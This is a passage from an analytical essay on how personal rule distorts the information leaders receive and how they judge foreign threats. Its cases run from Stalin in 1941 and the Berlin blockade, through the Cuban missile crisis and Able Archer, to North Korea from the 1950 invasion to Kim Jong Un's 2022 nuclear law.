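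Fitin had reason to make his service look good, but a note in Stalin's handwriting supports the story. According to the historian Kirill Anderson, in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, about a week before the attack Stalin wrote on a report that the agent was a disinformer, and added some abuse. Fitin and Merkulov then went back to their offices and telegraphed Berlin to check the message, because Fitin had begun to worry about what would happen if the agent was wrong. The invasion began before they received a reply.

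Fitin owed his job to the purges. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow recalled almost all its intelligence chiefs from abroad, and many of them fell victim to the repression. The party drafted about 800 educated members, gave them six months' training, and made Fitin head of foreign intelligence seven months after he joined. Many of his officers knew little of any foreign language. The service still gave Stalin the correct date of the invasion, although the loyalty–competence trade-off would lead us to expect poor work from it.

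Two successive heads of Soviet military intelligence reacted differently to the purges. Ivan Proskurov, who ran it until July 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him, and he was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, wrote off warnings of invasion as British or German disinformation, according to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book. Golikov's career prospered. In 1965 he admitted, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph quotes this confession in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018), where he argues with the historian Geoffrey Roberts over how far Stalin's personality was to blame.

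Stalin was sure that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before he had dealt with Britain, and German deception encouraged this belief. Murphy prints two letters in which Hitler supposedly assured Stalin that the troops were in the east to escape British bombing, though some historians may doubt that they are genuine. Stalin also suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into the war, which was reasonable because Britain was fighting Germany alone. Some of the evidence was ambiguous. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, stresses that the reports reaching Stalin did not all agree, and Steury thinks Murphy accepts too many of them as clear warnings.

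Roberts sees this as a political calculation, since Stalin wanted to put off the war until 1942 and feared that mobilizing would provoke Hitler. Bar-Joseph replies that Stalin's generals wanted to put it off too. Yet from May, Georgy Zhukov, the chief of staff, and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, judged war highly likely and asked for precautions, nearly all of which Stalin refused until the last day. This is a good argument that the threat could have been judged better from the evidence than Stalin judged it. It is a weaker argument for Bar-Joseph's further claim that paranoia explains why Stalin and his generals differed, because Stalin, unlike the generals, was responsible for keeping the peace.

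Fear did affect whether the generals acted on their judgement. Zhukov wrote that if he had defied Stalin's orders, he would have gone straight to the cellars of Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Steury concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that the fault was Stalin's alone. That understates Golikov's responsibility, since a year of his reports gave Stalin expert support for what he already believed. But Stalin rejected Fitin's report even though it reached him undistorted, so honest reports from Golikov might not have changed his mind.

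In June 1941 deterrence failed against Hitler, not Stalin. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky thinks Stalin placed his army on the border partly as a demonstration of force. Hitler was unimpressed, and his intelligence services had badly underestimated Soviet strength. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, but that he would have invaded even if he had known. He was speaking to an ally during the war and wanted to sound resolute, but if he meant it, better intelligence would not have deterred him.

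### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 Stalin had to judge how far he could push the United States, which could destroy Soviet cities when he couldn't destroy American ones. The United States, Britain and France occupied western Germany and the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. That June they announced a new currency for their zones in western Germany, a step towards a West German state. Stalin closed the roads, railways and waterways to West Berlin. He hoped that the Western governments would either reopen negotiations over the whole of Germany or leave the city.

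*Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) examines the crisis, during which the American nuclear force was much weaker than its reputation. In 1948 the United States had 50 bombs, and until the middle of the year only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber command and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target. The Soviet Union had about twice as many people under arms as the United States, and American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in six months or less.

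Stalin was still careful in blockading Berlin. He began with minor harassment of trains in the spring of 1948, which let him see how the Americans reacted. His forces in Germany made no preparations for an offensive. When the Americans and British started supplying the city by air, Soviet officers kept working beside Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the air routes, and the Soviets did not jam the airlift's radar. West Berliners could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone. In October 1948 American intelligence reported that this trade met most of the western sectors' needs. Stalin had many ways to tighten the blockade and used few of them. He lifted it in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, where the Western powers secured confirmation of their access to the city and conceded nothing on West Germany.

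Stalin's power was as personal in 1948 as it had been in 1941, and at least one of the reports he worked from was rosy. That spring the Soviet military administration in Germany told Moscow that its restrictions on Berlin had dealt American and British prestige a strong blow, and that Germans believed the Western powers were in retreat. This is the kind of thing aides write when they know what their superior hopes to hear, though the officers may have believed it. The larger miscalculation had nothing to do with dictatorship, because officials on both sides doubted that aircraft could supply a city of Berlin's size.

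Avey argues that fear of the bomb helped to keep Stalin within these limits. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves, but after Hiroshima he privately told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". On 30 June 1948, within a week of the full blockade, the Politburo approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, Stalin remarked that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tested their own bomb on the Soviet Union.

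None of this shows that Stalin considered the risk of an American nuclear strike when he planned the blockade, and Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that he did. Stalin also had a devastated country to rebuild and knew what American industry could produce in a long war. These reasons for caution are hard to separate because each made a general war look ruinous. Whichever mattered most, Stalin understood the main danger and avoided it, even though he terrified his advisers. He may even have been well informed about the details. In July 1948 Washington sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. These planes couldn't carry nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence probably knew this, and Soviet behaviour didn't change.

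In both 1941 and 1948, Stalin avoided anything that might start a war he didn't feel ready for. This caution was disastrous in 1941, when Germany was already determined to attack, but it worked in 1948, when the Western powers wanted to avoid war. He was less cautious in 1950, when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South.

### Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev dominated the Soviet leadership in 1962, but he had to take major decisions to the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. Vladimir Malin, a party official, kept brief notes of its meetings. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), Khrushchev proposed on 21 May that the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba and announce them afterwards. "This will be an offensive policy," he said.

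Khrushchev had several reasons for putting missiles in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that published papers from the family of his deputy Anastas Mikoyan. He believed an American invasion of Cuba was only a matter of time, he felt humiliated by the American missiles in Turkey, and the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons. He expected the missiles in Cuba to stay hidden until they were ready, and he thought Kennedy would then put up with them, as Khrushchev had put up with the ones in Turkey.

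Mikoyan disagreed with Khrushchev to his face. According to HistoryNet's review of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, Mikoyan said that Cuba's thin palm trees could not hide launchers, and that the Americans would find the launchers and bomb them, probably killing Soviet soldiers. He asked what Moscow would do then. He raised the subject again over the following days until Khrushchev told him to drop it. The Presidium took two meetings and four days to approve the plan. Khrushchev had fifteen other senior leaders sign the military's proposal so that none of them could disown it later.

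*Blundering on the Brink*, by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, uses military files declassified in 2022 to trace the Soviet plan to hide missiles under Cuba's palm trees. Khrushchev sent Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the missile forces, to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. Biryuzov, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, reported that the palms would conceal them. In July Igor Statsenko, the general who commanded the missile division, flew over the sites and found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart, covering a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues reported this at once, but Radchenko and Zubok think the news never reached Khrushchev.

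The rest of Radchenko and Zubok's essay, which Vandenbroeck reproduces in *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, traces where the warnings stopped. In June a Soviet adviser from Havana began to tell Khrushchev that American U-2 spy planes would see everything, and Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky kicked him under the table. The commander in Cuba twice asked to move some of the missiles to better sites. The general staff refused, in some cases simply because the new sites didn't match its directive. Radchenko and Zubok blame a broken feedback mechanism, and the files support this. But Khrushchev had already heard the central objection from Mikoyan in May. Biryuzov's report gave him an excuse to consider it answered, and he continued to do so because everyone below Biryuzov stayed silent.

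Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba was only partly a failure of deterrence. When he made it in May, he had no explicit threat to weigh, because Kennedy did not publicly warn against offensive missiles there until early September, when the first ones were days from port. But Khrushchev did not stop the shipments after the warning.

An American plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba on 14 October. On the evening of the 22nd, Khrushchev learned that Kennedy was about to speak, and the Presidium met through the night. Malin's notes, in *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), show Khrushchev saying that he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the Americans and had no wish for war, but now feared one. "They can attack, and we will respond," he said. He talked about using short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing. Malinovsky advised waiting for the speech, because early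 preparations might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. The Presidium ended the meeting by ordering the troops in Cuba not to fire any nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow. By the next day Khrushchev had told most of the ships still at sea to turn back, but one carrying 68 nuclear warheads was close enough to Cuba to reach port.

On 25 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that the missiles might have to come out in exchange for an American promise not to invade. The fuller set of notes, *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), records his reason as "if we fire, they will also fire". He joked about Kennedy's nerves and insisted that the deal was neither capitulation nor cowardice, and everyone endorsed him. Two days later, according to *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he judged that the Americans probably wouldn't attack after all, and he added the removal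 of their missiles in Turkey to his terms. He also asked whether the whole thing had been a mistake, and said they could assess that later.

Events then frightened Khrushchev. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow, and Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. On 28 October, less than six days after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles.

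Khrushchev's colleagues agreed with him both when he sent the missiles and when he withdrew them, so it is hard to credit collective leadership with the reversal. The night of 22 October may be an exception. Alexander Fursenko's *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962* (2006) gives Mikoyan a critical part in that meeting, although the system discouraged open disagreement. Mikoyan had opposed the deployment from the start, which few men would have survived under Stalin, and he certainly changed policy in November. About a hundred smaller nuclear weapons were still in Cuba, and the Americans didn't know about them. On 11 November Khrushchev cabled Mikoyan that nobody was thinking of removing these weapons and that the Cubans would probably get them eventually. Mikoyan's daily talks with Castro convinced him that this was far too dangerous. On 20 November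 Castro told Cuba's representative at the United Nations to use the weapons as leverage in negotiations. Mikoyan then advised taking them home, and on 22 November he told Castro that they were going.

The military learned much less. Khrushchev wanted to present the affair as a success, so nobody was punished for the mistaken advice that palm trees would hide the missiles, and Biryuzov became chief of the general staff the following March.

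### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake, suspecting an attack that nobody was planning. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and military intelligence would work together to detect the preparations, in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, and from the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police.

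In February 1983 Moscow told officers at the KGB's London station to count lighted windows at government buildings after hours and to note where important officials parked. They were to look for blood drives and a rise in the price paid to donors, although British donors were not paid. They were also to watch church leaders and bankers, who might have advance notice of an attack. By late 1984 the KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators.

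Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who sent nothing would look idle or seem to question the leadership's judgement. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. This is Prendergast's yes-man model applied to a whole agency. Everyone knew what the leadership suspected, and no one could prove it wrong, because a day without an attack didn't rule out one the next month.

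Suppose Moscow initially puts the chance of an American attack at one in a thousand, and thinks each warning sign is twice as likely to appear if the Americans are preparing one. Ten independent signs would double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024 and raising the chance to about one half. But if officers would have reported ten signs whatever the Americans were doing, the reports contain no information about an attack, and Moscow's estimate should stay at one in a thousand.

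A leader who believes the enemy is preparing to attack feels pressure to strike first. In terms of the decision rule, his estimate of the risk from refraining has gone up. American Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany at the end of 1983, added to this pressure because they could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly staff exercise in which headquarters practised the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used a new format for coded messages. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram during the exercise, reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that it might be the countdown to a first strike. The Soviet air force readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air intelligence officer in Europe,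 noticed the activity and advised against raising the Western alert. He didn't know about the Soviet fears, and his advice may have prevented each side from alarming the other further.

Researchers still disagree about how close this came to war. In an estimate of May 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and were talking up the threat for political effect. In 1990 the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence and thought the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". The researcher Nate Jones, who helped get that review declassified in 2015, takes the danger seriously. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, from Warsaw Pact archives, that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was barely working by then. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev,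 a senior officer on the Soviet general staff in 1983, later told an American journalist that he didn't remember Able Archer.

The Soviet air force did put aircraft on alert, but a careful air force would do that when its opponent was rehearsing a nuclear war nearby. There is little evidence that anyone in the Politburo seriously considered striking first. Better information was also available. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent inside NATO headquarters, has said he reported that no attack was coming. At most, the evidence shows that the KGB had built a system for producing alarm, and that in November 1983 the men in charge either disbelieved its warnings or were too afraid of a nuclear war to act on them.

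### Personal power and the correction of mistakes

| | Who held power | Main mistake | Where it came from | Corrected in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1941 | Stalin alone | Hitler would deal with Britain first | Stalin, with help from Golikov and German deception | No |
| 1948–49 | Stalin alone | The West couldn't supply Berlin by air | Shared by officials on both sides | Yes, after about eleven months |
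| 1962 | Khrushchev, with Presidium approval | The missiles would stay secret and Kennedy would accept them | Khrushchev, then Biryuzov | Yes, within a week |
| 1981–83 | Andropov and a collective leadership | The United States might be planning a surprise attack | Andropov, then officers who doubted it | RYAN went on for years, but nobody attacked |

A leader's personal power seems to have mattered most for what happened to people who disagreed with him. Under Stalin, Proskurov died and Zhukov gave way, while Mikoyan argued with Khrushchev and kept his job. This fits McDermott's worry about leaders whom nobody dares to correct. But Mikoyan's objections didn't prevail in May 1962, and under Khrushchev a general's warning could still get lost in the chain of command even when his life wasn't threatened.

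RYAN developed under a collective leadership. Andropov became general secretary in November 1982, but he was seriously ill for much of his time in office and shared power with the defence and foreign ministers. His officers feared for their careers more than for their lives, and that was enough to distort their reports. Collective leadership offers little protection against distorted reports if all the leaders read the same agency's telegrams.

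Whether a leader recovered from a mistake depended heavily on how much time he had to correct it. Stalin watched the Berlin airlift succeed for months before giving up, and Khrushchev had several days to respond after the Americans told him they had found the missiles in Cuba. In 1941, however, Stalin accepted no proof that Germany would attack until it invaded. Both retreats also came after an open confrontation with an opponent who could destroy Soviet cities, and both leaders understood that danger better than they had understood the details of their own operations.

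### What the archives leave out

Malin's notes on the Cuban crisis are terse. They list the people who spoke but often leave out what they said, so Mikoyan's objections don't appear in the notes for 21 May. A second official who took notes on 25 October filled more than a page with Khrushchev's remarks, including a joke the official then crossed out. Malin's version, *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), has a few lines. The archive's summary of the 28 October meeting, *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), notes that if anyone proposed a pre-emptive strike, Malin didn't write it down. Khrushchev's memoirs fill some gaps, but Garthoff points out in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Khrushchev composed them from memory, without official records, and told the story as he wanted people to remember it. Khrushchev also explained his motives to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962, in a conversation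 published by the Cold War International History Project (2024). He gave that account much closer to the events, but he already had reason to justify his retreat.

The evidence for the Stalin years is even thinner. Russian officials selected the documents published on 1941, and Avey had to reconstruct much of the Berlin crisis from what Soviet leaders told American diplomats. Even a complete file would show what Stalin read and ordered, but historians would still have to infer what he believed. The KGB's own records on RYAN remain closed, so outsiders cannot compare what the London officers wrote with what Andropov read, or determine how much of the alarm came from the stations and how much headquarters added.

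## North Korea: the 1950 invasion and what can be inferred since

North Korea has never opened its archives, so historians know its decisions mainly from the files of its allies. Those files cover the 1950 invasion well. Kim Il Sung, the country's first ruler, invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 after asking Stalin for permission for more than a year. Russian president Boris Yeltsin gave a set of the Soviet documents to Seoul in June 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*, and Russian scholars have since quoted others. The documents record what Kim told the Soviets while trying to persuade them, but contain much less about what his own officers told him.

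### What Kim told Stalin

The Soviet Union and the United States divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945, and by 1949 each half had a government that wanted to absorb the other. That March, Kim Il Sung told Stalin in Moscow that his army was stronger than the South's, that a powerful guerrilla movement was fighting there, and that southerners would help him. Stalin refused to approve an invasion, saying that the northern army lacked overwhelming superiority and that American troops still in the South would interfere (Weathersby 2002, *Should We Fear This?*).

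Those troops left in June. By September Kim had a smaller plan, to seize the Ongjin peninsula on the west coast, and Stalin ordered his embassy to question him about it. Grigory Tunkin, the chargé d'affaires, reported the answers in *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1949). Kim didn't expect much help from the southern guerrillas, but his foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, who had led the communists in the South, thought it would be significant. On 12 September Kim said that starting a civil war would make a bad impression on the people, but the next day he said they would welcome it. Tunkin attributed this change to a Soviet Korean party secretary who had come to interpret.

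Tunkin advised against even the small operation. He thought it would probably grow into a civil war, and that after losing China the Americans would intervene more decisively in Korea. Two senior Soviet officials, Andrei Gromyko and Nikolai Bulganin, drafted a reply to Kim warning that "the Americans will certainly move their troops into South Korea". A later draft predicted that Washington would first seek approval from the United Nations, which is roughly what happened nine months later.

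Kim tried again at a lunch in Pyongyang on 17 January 1950. The Soviet ambassador, Terentii Shtykov, described it in *Telegram Shtykov to Vyshinsky on a Luncheon* (1950). Kim said he couldn't sleep for thinking about unification, and that he might lose the people's trust if it took too long. He also hinted that he could turn to Mao Zedong, who had just won the civil war in China. Kim had been drinking, but Shtykov thought he had planned the conversation.

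| Kim's forecasts | Help from southerners | Speed of victory | American response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1949 | Strong guerrillas and a friendly population | No forecast | No forecast, though Stalin expected the Americans to interfere |
| September 1949 | Little from the guerrillas | No quick victory in a full war | Ships, aircraft, advisers, and Japanese or Chinese troops |
| January 1950 | Guerrillas "will not decide the question" | Seoul within several days | No forecast |
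| April 1950 | A major uprising | Three days | No intervention |

### Why Stalin agreed

In his reply of 30 January, published with Shtykov's *Ciphered telegram* (1950), Stalin said he was ready to help but that the attack must not involve "too great a risk". Kim and Pak spent most of April in Moscow. According to a Soviet summary of the talks that Weathersby prints, Stalin told them that conditions had changed because China could now spare troops for Korea, the Americans had let the Chinese communists win, and the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. He also had information from the United States that the prevailing mood there was against interfering. Weathersby thinks this information probably came from a secret policy paper of December 1949, which left mainland Asia outside the American defence perimeter, and that Donald Maclean, a British spy in Washington, could have passed it on.

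Stalin was still worried. He told Kim not to expect Soviet troops and made the invasion conditional on Mao's approval. Consulting Mao should have given Stalin a second opinion, but when Mao warned in May that the Americans might step in, Kim repeated Stalin's own argument that they had left China without fighting. Mao also depended on his new alliance with Moscow and was in a poor position to refuse.

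American signals were mixed. On 12 January Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, gave a speech that left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter, and critics have blamed him for the war ever since. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, finds little sign that the speech mattered. Kim didn't mention it at the lunch five days later, and he may have believed a mistaken newspaper report that South Korea was inside the perimeter. But a former North Korean journalist recalled that the speech greatly excited Kim, and a former Soviet official said that Stalin studied it carefully. Both accounts are late recollections, and the one released document in which communist leaders discuss the speech is about China. Signs of American support for South Korea included a $100 million aid package, which Congress approved in March, and visits to Seoul by high-ranking Americans.

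Washington had neither promised nor planned to fight for South Korea. A spy could therefore report American policy accurately and still lead Stalin to the wrong forecast. Tunkin made a better forecast by asking what the Americans would feel they had to do after losing China. Since nobody had threatened Kim or Stalin with war over Korea, the invasion is weak evidence that dictators ignore clear threats.

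Another reading is that Stalin wanted the Americans to fight. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* bases this on a letter to the Czechoslovak leader Klement Gottwald, who had asked why the Soviet delegate missed the UN vote authorizing intervention. Stalin replied that he had wanted to give the Americans a free hand to commit more foolishness. But he was defending himself to an ally after the fact. His earlier cables show him trying to avoid an American intervention, and on 20 June he kept Soviet personnel off the landing ships to avoid giving the Americans a pretext.

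### Was Kim misinformed, or was he selling the war?

Kim's forecasts grew more optimistic as Stalin came closer to agreeing. Some of this optimism may have been honest. Between September 1949 and April 1950, China became a communist state and signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, so Kim had reason to think the Americans would be more hesitant. But the guerrillas had grown weaker, because South Korean forces had spent the winter hunting them down. Kim had said in January that the guerrillas wouldn't decide the war, yet three months later he was promising a major uprising, and Pak added that 200,000 party members would lead it. Kim was most likely telling Stalin what would get the plan approved.

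Kim probably believed that the Americans would stay out or arrive too late, since he was risking his own rule on it. In September, when he had less reason to be optimistic, he had listed American ships and aircraft among the likely responses, but not an American army. In the decision rule, Mao's promise of troops lowered the risk of ruin from attacking, while Kim's fear of losing public trust raised the risk from waiting.

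Kim's army took Seoul in three days, but no mass uprising followed. The Americans intervened, and by October they had broken his army. On 13 October Stalin told Kim that further resistance was hopeless and that he should evacuate to China or the Soviet Union. The Chinese decided the next day to fight after all, which saved him. Kim's government later condemned Pak to death as an American spy.

Ordinary failures of reporting also played a part. In April 1949 Stalin asked Shtykov about intelligence that the South was about to invade. Shtykov found that North Korea's security department had received the reports but had not passed them to its minister or to Kim, although Soviet military intelligence had them. Shtykov then repeated Stalin's fears back to him with supporting detail, but failed to mention that Washington was restraining the South, which Soviet agents in Seoul must have known. Kurkov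 (2025), in *T.F. Shtykov*, calls him the key link between Stalin and Kim, so his caution about contradicting Stalin could mislead both governments.

### Confrontations since 1953

The war ended in an armistice in July 1953. North Korea has not invaded again, but it has attacked South Koreans and Americans many times. In January 1968 a team of 31 commandos got close to the South Korean president's residence in Seoul before police stopped them. Two days later the North seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, and held its crew for eleven months. The United States sent ships and hundreds of aircraft to the region but, already fighting in Vietnam, did not strike. That autumn about 120 more commandos landed on the South's east coast to set up guerrilla bases. Villagers reported them, and South Korean forces killed nearly all of them. Kim Il Sung was apparently still overestimating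 his support in the South, eighteen years after the uprising he had expected there failed to happen.

Kim Il Sung judged American power more carefully. On 18 August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the demilitarized zone. Three days later American and South Korean troops cut the tree down, with B-52 bombers overhead and an aircraft carrier nearby. The North Koreans didn't resist, and Kim sent a message calling the killings regrettable. It is not clear whether he had ordered them or whether local officers had gone further than he wanted.

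His son Kim Jong Il was in power in March 2010, when a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international inquiry blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In November the North shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. South Korea then announced another live-fire drill there, and the North threatened a heavier attack. The South held the drill on 20 December with fighter jets ready to retaliate. North Korea did nothing and said the exercise wasn't worth a response.

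In 1976 and 2010, the North stopped when its opponents showed that they were prepared to fight. This suggests that its rulers at least noticed strong signals. The 1968 raid on Seoul is harder to explain as good judgement, because killing South Korea's president could easily have started a war and the outcome depended on a few policemen. *New Evidence on North Korea* (Weathersby, 2004) describes the exasperation and embarrassment that the North's violent provocations caused its allies.

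The long record of survival is only weak evidence that the ruler is well informed. If an informed ruler picks provocations that each carry a 1 percent chance of ruinous war, and a reckless one picks provocations that each carry a 5 percent chance, the informed ruler has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten of them and the reckless one about 60 percent. Ten escapes should therefore raise the odds that the ruler is well informed by a factor of only about 1.5. A selection effect weakens the evidence further, since a ruler who had guessed badly would no longer be there to study.

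### What reaches Kim Jong Un

Some bad news clearly reaches Kim Jong Un, who has ruled since December 2011. In May 2025 he watched a new destroyer tip over at its launch in Chongjin. State media reported the accident, Kim called it a criminal act, and the authorities detained several officials. In January 2026 he sacked a vice premier, Yang Sung Ho, in a speech at a machine factory. According to state media cited by the Manila Bulletin (2026), he said that officials had wasted large amounts of money and labour there, and that he had watched Yang closely since criticizing him in December. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jong Un Dismisses Vice Premier During Factory Inspection* adds that he complained of officials protecting themselves.

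These episodes show that Kim doesn't rely entirely on good news from his ministers. But Kim was present when the ship capsized, so nobody could have hidden it from him. Dismissing Yang in front of an audience may also have taught other officials to hide problems for longer.

Other problems took years to come out, or at least to be punished. In July 2026 Kim denounced Pak Hui-chol, a senior official in the bureau through which the party supervises the army. State media, quoted in The Korea Times' *NK leader denounces corruption in military at rare meeting* (2026), accused Pak of four years of bribery and abuses of authority. If the charges are true, either one of the men responsible for watching the army had escaped scrutiny himself, or Kim knew what he was doing and tolerated it. The charges may also be a pretext, since state media also accused Pak of creating "special illusions about him",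 which sounds like building a following. In August Kim dismissed his defence minister, No Kwang Chol, in a reshuffle and moved him to a lower post in the munitions department, according to The New Indian Express' *Kim Jong Un dismisses North Korea's defence minister* (2026). Outsiders can infer almost nothing from this demotion about what No had been reporting.

False statistics seem to be a continuing problem. Daily NK, a Seoul news site that relies on anonymous contacts inside the country, described a 13 March 2026 order that industrial managers stop inflating production figures or risk dismissal. In June, Daily NK (2026) reported that officials in the main rice-growing region feared severe punishment for inaccurate planting reports. The Korea Times (2026) noted that state media were still praising a coal mine that month for beating its target by more than 1,000 tons. Officials who may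 be punished both for missing a target and for lying about it will probably report the same figures as their neighbours.

The state also collects information from ordinary citizens. Daily NK reported that in 2025 security officers summoned local organizers to explain a law on mass reporting. Informers may help Kim find thieves and dissidents, but they also make everyone else more guarded, as Wintrobe warned.

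| Type of evidence | Reliability | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State media on sackings and failures | High for the event, low for the reasons | Kim decides what to publish |
| Daily NK on orders and fears | Low to moderate | One anonymous source for each story |
| Defectors | Good on their own workplaces, poor on Kim | Very few ever briefed him |
| South Korean intelligence on purges | Moderate at best | Outsiders can't see the basis for it |
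| Anonymous press reports of executions or illness | Low until confirmed | Nobody can check them |

State media are a poor guide to what Kim believes, because they tell different audiences different things. In one week of September 2026, they kept the domestic public from hearing that the Defence Ministry had warned of a possible nuclear response against the United States (Chung, *North Korea hides missile launch from civilian populace as officials lambast US*, 2026). Admissions that embarrass the regime are more informative. That month, state media quoted Kim as saying that the party's ideological work was falling behind a changing environment (Chung, *North Korea’s propagandists aren’t keeping up with societal changes, Kim says*, 2026).

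Defectors can describe how officials write reports but seldom what happens to those reports at the top. Thae Yong-ho, who left the North Korean embassy in London in 2016, could describe what diplomats sent home better than what Kim made of it. Intelligence agencies have made conspicuous mistakes. Early in 2016 South Korean officials said that Kim had executed his army chief, Ri Yong Gil, but Ri reappeared that May with new posts. In 2020 rumours spread that Kim himself had died, until state television showed him opening a fertilizer factory. The Asia Business Daily discusses the episode in *To Prevent North Korea-Originated 'Infodemic,' Government's Monopoly on North Korea Information Must*. Jeong (2024), in *The News of 'North Korean Authorities Publicly Executing 30 Middle School Students'*, criticizes reports from unnamed sources that nobody else can verify.

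Almost all of this evidence is about factories, farms and corruption, which Kim can check for himself. It is therefore weak evidence that he is well informed about American retaliation, which he can't check.

### The 2022 nuclear law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on when it would use nuclear weapons. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes its main provisions. Kim alone decides on nuclear use, but if an enemy attack endangers his command and control, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. In May 2026 Fox News presented this as a new constitutional provision, though the wording matches the 2022 law.

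The constitution released that month does say that Kim may delegate authority over nuclear weapons to a command organization. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the provision only publicizes arrangements that have probably existed for years. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the provision as the first mention of delegation and links it to North Korea's growing number of mobile launchers, which could lose contact with Pyongyang in a war. The disagreement is partly about words, because someone else would already have to carry out any strike after Kim's death. Neither text shows whether he has given anyone the means to launch.

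The provision for automatic retaliation may make a crisis safer in one respect. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if a nuclear attack looks likely. If Kim thinks automatic retaliation will deter such a strike, he has less reason to fire first. But as with Saddam's orders to his missile crews, the ruler's fear of ruin no longer restrains the officers who would fire.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that during a crisis there is a 1 percent chance that a real attack cuts off Kim's command post and a 5 percent chance that a technical fault or a stray missile does. An officer who has lost contact and knows nothing else would be wrong about five times in six if he assumed a real attack. Even if honest advisers had given Kim a perfect understanding of American intentions, that would not help this officer.

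Another provision leaves more room for Kim's own errors because it allows nuclear use when a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". An aide who exaggerates the enemy's readiness to attack could persuade Kim that this condition has been met.

### Telling an informed ruler from a lucky one

Outsiders don't know what Kim reads about the United States, whether anyone contradicts him, how likely he thinks retaliation is, or what his missile officers would do if they lost contact with him. His restraint so far could reflect a sound understanding of the danger, an exaggerated fear of the Americans, or a situation in which he has nothing to gain that is worth the risk.

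Some observations would help to distinguish an informed ruler from a lucky one. An informed ruler should become more careful when his opponents become readier to fight, even if they don't show it publicly, and should respond to a specific private warning. A lucky ruler's provocations would follow his own grievances or the domestic calendar, whatever his opponents were doing. If Kim repeatedly had to apologize, put his forces on sudden alert or sack his foreign policy advisers after an opponent reacted, he had probably expected a different reaction. The best sign of an informed ruler would be an official who was promoted for correctly warning him about a foreign danger.

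Most of this evidence would be secret, and few foreigners are in Pyongyang to notice the rest. In November 2026 North Korea expelled the head of Switzerland's newly opened diplomatic office, as Chung (2026) reported in *Kim Jong Un focuses on homefront doctrine as North Korea cuts ties*.

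## Insider and intelligence accounts of Putin, Maduro and Khamenei

Foreigners know little about what Kim Jong Un hears, but three other rulers have recently misjudged an opponent. People close to them began talking about it soon afterwards. Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022 expecting a quick victory. Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, refused American demands to leave office until US commandos seized him on 3 January 2026. Eight weeks later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran.

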